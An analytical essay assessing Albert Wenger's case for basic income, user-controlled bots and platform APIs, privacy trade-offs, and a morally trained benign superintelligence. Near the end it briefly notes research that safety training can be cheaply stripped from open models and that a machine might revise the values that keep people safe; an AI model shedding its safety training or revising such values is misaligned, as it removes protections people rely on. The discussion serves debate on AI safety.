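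Hamilton, deCamara and Ford (2026) concluded in *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot* that people in Hudson had not significantly reduced their work and that this debunked the fear of idleness, but their data cannot support a claim that strong. In the group that started in 2020, employment rose from 33 per cent in January 2021 to 85.7 per cent in summer 2023, then settled in the mid-60s. But January 2021 was in the middle of the pandemic, and only seven people in that group answered the summer 2023 survey. In the 2022 group, employment fell from 85.7 per cent to the mid-50s. By July 2025, only 22 of the 128 recipients were answering the surveys.

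Even the starting employment figures are uncertain. Hamilton (2022), in *HudsonUP Basic Income Pilot*, reported that 16 per cent of the group that joined in 2021 had been working before payments began, which made a later figure of 40 per cent look like a large gain. The final report excluded retired and disabled people and put the same group's starting rate at 46 per cent.

The interviews are more useful. A hotel worker who had lost a job could take the time to find a suitable one, and a self-employed mother took six months off with her baby. These are the freedoms Wenger hoped for, and the payments were only half the monthly sum he proposes. Still, more than 60 per cent of respondents in each group could not cover a $400 emergency in summer 2025. Some recipients also wanted the money to go to people who needed it more, which would make it means-tested rather than universal.

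Of the trials, OpenResearch's is the hardest to reconcile with Wenger's argument. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the $1,000 payments lowered participation in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' yearly income was about $1,800 lower than the comparison group's. The reduction in work was moderate, far from a mass exit. But the largest share of the freed time went to leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. Wenger had told the TEDx audience to expect more teaching and caring, and his hope of cheaper education and health care depended on that increase.

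The German results fit Wenger's argument better. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 other people and found no effect on whether recipients had a job, though with so few recipients the study could have missed a change of up to five percentage points. Recipients said they worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and about 3 per cent more of them enrolled in training or education. The estimated loss of tax and social insurance revenue was about €90 per person a month, or 7.5 per cent of the payment. In *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues also reported better mental health. In the American trial, well-being improved in the first year and then fell back to the comparison group's level.

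The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the German participants lived alone and mostly had jobs, while the Americans had low incomes and many had families. In both countries, most people who had jobs kept them.

### Dignity, insurance and "a shot at it"

Wenger says that people tie their purpose to a job because schools and the Protestant work ethic taught them to. He said in the 2019 speech that people in the Middle Ages would have found this absurd and named religion or their community as their purpose. McLean told him on Capitalisn't that this had opened her mind, though she was not sure she agreed. The history shows that people can find purpose outside work, but medieval villagers had a church and a community to provide it, and a driver whose job disappears at 55 may have neither.

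In *We need to stop competing with machines and start complementing them* (2020), an interviewer for Germany's Basic Income Pilot Project objected that people want meaningful work and Wenger was offering them €1,000 as a consolation, which the trade union leader Hoffmann had called a "severance payment". Wenger replied that people should do the work that others would rather have from a human being, such as cooking or music, and that they do it best when they choose it freely. He had said earlier in the interview that workers who can afford to refuse a job can bargain for better conditions. That bargaining argument is good for workers whom employers still need, but weaker for someone whose work a machine now does more cheaply, because refusing a job gives a worker no leverage if nobody is offering one.

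Zingales doubted that a basic income was the right tool. He said that unemployment insurance can already provide a safety net and that universal health insurance should come first. Wenger did not respond to either point. He could have said that unemployment insurance runs out and usually excludes people who quit, so it generally doesn't help people leave a bad job. Hamilton and colleagues' findings in Hudson support Zingales on health care. They found that the payments could not make up for poor access to care, and they called for universal coverage.

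Zingales also asked whether most people freed from work would produce knowledge. Universities give professors a secure income, but only after checking that they are likely to keep doing research. Wenger said that not everyone has to produce great work, and that society only needs more people to have "a shot at it". He added that most tenured professors would work hard anyway. That reply partly concedes the point, since a universal payment would not select unusually driven people as universities do.

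Zingales objected that helping more people did not require paying everyone, and that many would rather play video games. Wenger answered that America had run the Apollo programme when high schools did not require mathematics. Zingales pointed out that Wernher von Braun and others had come from Europe. They never returned to why the payment should be universal.

McLean later recalled, with some uncertainty, that Wenger would be satisfied if one person in a million contributed. Paying a million people $12,000 a year would cost $12 billion gross, enough to fund many research grants. That comparison is unfair to a policy whose main purpose is freedom, but it shows why the hope of new knowledge alone cannot justify the expense. The trials cannot test that hope either, because a study of 1,000 people would probably miss a contribution that one person in 10,000 makes.

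### A permanent scheme for everyone

When McLean asked for the best objection to basic income, Wenger chose the feeling that it is "too utopian". That was convenient, because affordability, which he had called the biggest practical objection in 2019, has to be answered with numbers. He could answer the charge of utopianism by saying that people had already changed nearly everything about how they lived when they took up farming and again when they built factories. These examples show that enormous changes happen, but they don't tell a legislature how to bring about the one he wants. Eric Newcomer had the same difficulty on his podcast, Newcomer, where he wanted to know how the United States could realistically introduce a basic income soon and found Wenger more interested in broad historical change.

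The trials leave much of the practical question open. Someone paid for three years has good reason to keep a career, and might behave differently with an income for life. Donors funded the German trial, so no participant paid higher taxes to support it. Its 107 recipients, in a country of more than 80 million, were too few to affect wages or rents, and Bernhard and colleagues warned that effects at a larger scale are "harder to predict". In a town as short of housing as Hudson, landlords might well raise rents if every tenant had another $500 a month. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) adds that such experiments, which pay a few low-income lottery winners, are not truly universal and cannot answer questions about the whole economy.

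Economists use models to study those questions, and the results depend heavily on how they set the models up. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) accepts that some form of basic income may become necessary if machines do nearly all work. But an equal payment to everyone doesn't by itself change the dollar gap between rich and poor, so its effect on that gap depends on who pays for it.

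*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) challenges Wenger's view that a basic income makes automation safe to welcome. If ten firms sell to the same public, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a tenth of the damage from the worker's lost spending, because that damage is spread across all ten. Each firm automates until s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the demand lost, N is the number of firms, α is the share of tasks automated, and kα is a cost that rises as automation goes further. Together the firms automate more than is good for them or their workers. A basic income does not appear in the equation, so in this model Wenger's policy would soften the harm by protecting people's living standards, but firms would still automate too much.

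*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) identifies funding as the main danger, because a state that promises a universal income on too small a tax base falls into runaway debt. It also finds that countries that own the AI need almost opposite policies from countries that pay to use it. Wenger recommends a basic income to Americans and Germans alike, but Germany would find it much harder to tax the profits from automation if most of them go to American companies.

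## Control over software, privacy and superintelligence

Besides a basic income, Wenger wants people to have informational freedom, or control over their own computing. He complained on Pod of Jake that although a smartphone is a supercomputer, companies reduce its owner to "an idiot with your thumbs" because nobody can write scripts for the Facebook, Twitter or Amazon app.

### The bot and the ride-hailing driver

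In the TEDx talk, Wenger introduced the "right to be represented by a bot" with an example from Facebook. He had once written something witty on someone's wall and couldn't find it, because Facebook didn't let users search their own wall posts. A bot, meaning software that acts for its user, could have clicked through the old posts for him. It could also have saved a copy of everything he wrote, so he could search it without Facebook's help. He later wrote on Continuations that a web browser is already such a bot, since it can run an ad blocker or a password manager on the user's instructions.

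His main example was ride-hailing. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar each had a separate app, which made it hard for a driver to work for more than one at a time. A single program connected to all three could accept rides by the driver's own rules, such as a limit on commission. If one service offered a $20 ride and kept 25 per cent, and another offered a $20 ride and kept 15 per cent, the program would take the second, and the driver would earn $17 instead of $15. If enough drivers used such programs, the more expensive service would run short of cars and have to lower its commission. Drivers could also join a new service, perhaps one they owned, without giving up their existing work. Wenger thought the threat of such newcomers would be enough to hold commissions down. He suggested that New York City try this by allowing services to operate there only if they gave access to drivers' software.

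But a new service also needs passengers, and drivers' bots don't supply them. Sidecar closed at the end of 2015. Drivers in New York launched a cooperative in 2021, and many drivers already switch between two apps, yet Uber still carries most of the city's ride-hailing passengers. Bots would put more pressure on commissions if passengers also had them and could compare every service's fares at once. The large services could still respond with bonuses for drivers who complete several trips in a row.

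### An interface with a capped price

Wenger came to see social networks as the harder problem. In *We Need Mandatory Enduser APIs for Social and Search Systems*, published on Continuations, he wrote that people boycotting Uber could delete it and use Lyft, but people who wanted to delete Facebook had no obvious alternative because their friends were on it. He concluded that the largest platforms should have to offer an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other programs can send them requests. He argued that users' software should be able to do anything through the API that users can do on the screen.

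On Capitalisn't, as transcribed by Chicago Booth Review, he added a price cap. A platform could charge no more than its average revenue from a user who pays nothing and sees advertisements. For Facebook in the United States and Canada, that was more than $200 a year in 2023. Someone living on $1,000 a month would probably keep the advertisements. Facebook might also lose money, because the users willing to pay are likely the ones advertisers value most, and they would pay only the average.

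Luigi Zingales compared the bot to "middleware", an idea promoted by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Middleware is software from an independent company that filters or ranks what a platform's users see. Wenger's bot would go further, because it could also post, reply or accept work. Zingales thought Fukuyama was "strategically vague" about how to bring middleware about. Wenger replied that the law should impose his mandate and price cap, but he gave no reason to think that legislators would pass it.

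After Wenger left the recording, Zingales called the bot "the right solution" but gave it "zero chance" in Congress because it would undermine the core of the platforms' business model. So far he has been right. In 2019 senators from both parties introduced the ACCESS Act, which would have let people delegate managing their accounts on large platforms to an outside service, but Congress has not passed it.

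Access to other people's data is a more serious problem than the price. The campaign to delete Facebook followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app had used Facebook's API to collect information about its users' friends. A bot that can read everything its user can read will also have access to friends' photographs and private messages. Unlike the quiz app, Wenger's bot would be under the user's control, but the friends would still have to trust software they had not chosen.

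### Two American laws

Wenger told Zingales there were two ways to make Facebook programmable. The government could order Facebook to open up, or it could let anyone who can write the software do so. He blamed two laws for preventing the second.

Wenger said the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it a federal crime to examine certain code, such as that of Facebook's app, and learn how to write a program that imitates it. This overstates the law, which forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works and has an exception for programmers who need to do so to make their own software work with someone else's. But the exception is narrow, and a small developer might not want to risk a lawsuit from Facebook by relying on it.

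The other law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Wenger said that people can commit a crime under it by using a system in ways its designers had not explicitly permitted. The Supreme Court had already narrowed the act in 2021. His main example was a company called Power, which let Facebook users authorise it to collect information from their accounts and send messages for them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Wenger objected on Continuations that the users had agreed to all of this and could have done the same things by hand. He wanted a bot himself to sort through 920 pending LinkedIn invitations.

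### Amazon against Perplexity

AI agents, which can carry out tasks on websites for their users, have revived the dispute. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a judge relied on the Power case in March 2026 when she barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. Wenger makes much the same complaint about platforms.

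The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. They considered the assistant a tool, however advanced. The requests to Amazon came from the user's browser, never directly from Perplexity's servers, so the user was the one gaining access.

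This is close to Wenger's view of the browser as a bot. But the reasoning mainly protects software that runs on a person's own device. A service that logs in from its own servers, as Power did, may still break the law. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service.

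The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and was accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how the requests reached Amazon, it could undermine the ruling.

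Amazon's decision to block Muse also exposes a weakness in Wenger's plan. He proposed bots as a defence against companies like Facebook, but Facebook's owner, Meta, makes Muse. If most people get their bots from a few large AI companies, those companies could steer what people buy, much as platforms now steer what they see. Wenger wants a personal bot to answer only to its user, but opening the platforms to bots would not guarantee that.

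Europe has gone further towards a mandate. The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main obligations have applied since March 2024, requires the largest platforms to give users free, continuous access to their own data, directly or through a service the user authorises. That would cover the archive of wall posts that Wenger wanted in his TEDx talk. Large messaging services such as WhatsApp must also exchange messages with smaller services on request. But the act doesn't give people a general right to use their own software to post, reply and filter the feed on a social network.

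### Privacy and weapons built at home

Bethany McLean told Wenger that she had recoiled at his book's claim that societies must eventually insist on less privacy as technology advances. Wenger answered that a person might one day be able to build something at home that could "destroy the planet in a millisecond", and that everyone else would have a legitimate interest in knowing about it.

Wenger had already made this argument in a 2018 talk at a conference in Berlin, straight after Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, had defended privacy. In *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, published on Continuations after the White House issued its 2023 executive order on AI, he based the argument on entropy, the tendency of ordered things to become disordered. He claimed that people's ability to destroy will therefore always grow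 faster than their ability to rebuild. In his view, governments could try to use draconian measures to suppress dangerous technology, or people could accept a "post privacy world" in which others would easily discover a biological weapon in someone's basement before its maker released it.

Entropy explains why it is easier to smash a vase than to make one, but it doesn't prove that attackers will always stay ahead. Besides rebuilding, defenders can vaccinate people, clean the air in buildings and restrict access to dangerous materials. Still, Wenger's fear about weapons is reasonable. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) also argues that superintelligence is fundamentally dangerous because it will confer power and lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies. If only one person in a hundred million wanted to use a weapon that could kill everyone, there would still be about eighty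 such people, and they would have to be stopped before they used it.

But this is a much stronger reason to monitor the things a weapon-maker needs, such as custom-made DNA or enriched uranium, than to open up everyone's medical records or messages.

Wenger denies that a world with less privacy needs a powerful state. In the small community where he grew up, neighbours would check on anyone who had not come out of the house for a day. But it would be harder for neighbours to notice someone modifying a virus in a basement, and someone would still need the authority to enter. Small communities can also be hard on people who live differently. Wenger accepts that people would first need much better protection from the consequences of disclosure.

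McLean's objection was about those consequences. Wenger had argued in the book that people with a basic income would not need to worry that an employer might learn about an expensive illness and refuse to hire them. She replied that they would still want privacy for many other reasons, and told him he was "a little bit cavalier about privacy". He did not return to health information. He said that Apple had restricted the identifiers advertisers use to track people, in the name of privacy, and had then become a large seller of advertising with its own data. That is a good argument against some privacy rules, but it doesn't address why someone might want to keep a diagnosis from their family.

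Wenger's position on privacy also conflicts with his case for bots. A bot with a private archive gives its user some control over information, and making most information public by default would remove much of that control.

### Would machines learn solidarity from people?

Wenger thinks automation can happen without AGI, but he told Pod of Jake that AGI raises the question of what makes humans human. His answer is knowledge, because people record things that others can understand and build on in another place or century, and even an intelligent fox can't do this. A machine that could use the full range of human knowledge and add to it would share this ability, and people would have to decide how to treat it.

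His book calls such machines "neohumans". A passage he reprinted in *Thinking About AI*, on Continuations, says that machines should have human rights if they are humans. He left open whether they would need emotions or consciousness to count as human, and warned against creating a large class of new humans and then mistreating them because nobody had recognised them as human.

Knowledge is a doubtful test of moral status. A newborn baby adds nothing to human knowledge, yet few people think it matters less. AI systems already write software and proofs that people use, but that alone doesn't show that they can be harmed. Wenger wants people to treat animals better, although animals fail his test. Whether a machine can suffer seems at least as important as whether it can write a book.

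Wenger also said that people should show solidarity with one another now, so that future machines will see that humans value it. If the machines "sort of want to be human", he said, they should show solidarity with humans too. The podcast's host warned more bluntly that machines might see how people treat cows and treat people the same way.

This argument seems less fanciful now than in 2021, because language models learn from a huge record of what people have written and done. But that record also includes slavery and war, and a few decades of better behaviour would add little to it. A machine could also learn that humans value solidarity without valuing it itself, just as a con artist can understand trust. And people who are kind to each other but cruel to animals may teach a machine to look after only its own kind. The host's example therefore suggests that how people treat weaker species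 matters more than how they treat each other, although Wenger called the treatment of other humans "even more important".

The best defence of his advice is that kindness is worthwhile whether or not any machine learns from it, but as a safety measure the advice relies heavily on chance.

### A benign superintelligence

In *Thinking About AI*, written while a petition for a six-month pause in AI research was circulating, Wenger called for well-funded efforts, probably by governments, to train a superintelligence on a large body of moral reasoning before it saw everything else. Companies instead train a model on text from the web first and then use human feedback to correct its behaviour, which Wenger likened to raising a child without moral guidance and occasionally telling it off.

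Wenger saw a good chance that a superintelligence would be benevolent, but he argued that any real possibility of human extinction calls for caution. He rejected both the proposed pause and the call by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, to shut down advanced AI development. He wrote that countries had failed to coordinate on more obvious threats, and he did not want governments to control who could buy computer chips. He preferred to prepare for disasters of every kind, partly by having chips made in many more places.

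A benign superintelligence would not by itself stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Either countries would still have to coordinate, or the benign system would need enough power to restrain its rivals. Wenger has suggested using such systems to detect home-made weapons, which would make mistakes in their values very harmful. Nielsen warns that much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, also speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Wenger's plan also needs values that nobody can easily remove. He thinks this is possible but "extremely hard", and has cited research showing how cheaply people can strip the safety training from an open model, one that anyone can download and modify.

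More chip factories would make production harder to disrupt but would also make it harder to keep chips from someone building a dangerous system.

Wenger also worried about how to warn the public. In *Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas*, published on Continuations, he wrote that people might stop listening if nothing terrible happened soon, and that some would see talk of extinction as a distraction from bias and inequality. He also suspected that companies such as OpenAI might use the fear to get governments to hold back their competitors. He recommended measured, persistent warnings, but was glad of Yudkowsky's uncompromising position because it made concern about extinction sound more sensible.

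For the short term, Wenger wanted AI companies to disclose what they trained their models on and how much the training cost, and to give others access through an API. He preferred a temporary, voluntary halt to much larger open models over a government ban, since few organisations could afford to train them. But Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released larger open models since then.

By 2025 Wenger was writing more about which values AI should have. On Continuations, where he shared part of his conversation with Johnathan Bi, he argued that science discards failed theories while philosophers go on studying useless ones, so technology has advanced without moral progress. This leaves out the abolition of slavery and votes for women, which came in the same centuries as steam power and electricity. He also funded research on how to build values into AI. He had begun asking Claude, Anthropic's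 AI model, to suggest improvements to his philosophy posts, and later wrote a series of them called "Toward a Universal Moral Core".

A fixed moral core could hold back moral progress. *Machine Morality and Moral Progress* argues that building today's moral consensus into machines risks reinforcing it, and that trying to build in more progressive norms can also inhibit progress. A consensus from 1800 would have accepted slavery in much of the world, and today's consensus accepts the industrial meat production that Wenger condemns. His view that critical inquiry is the central humanist value suggests a partial answer, since a machine that shared this value could question the rest of what it had learned. But a machine free to revise its values might also revise the ones that keep people safe.
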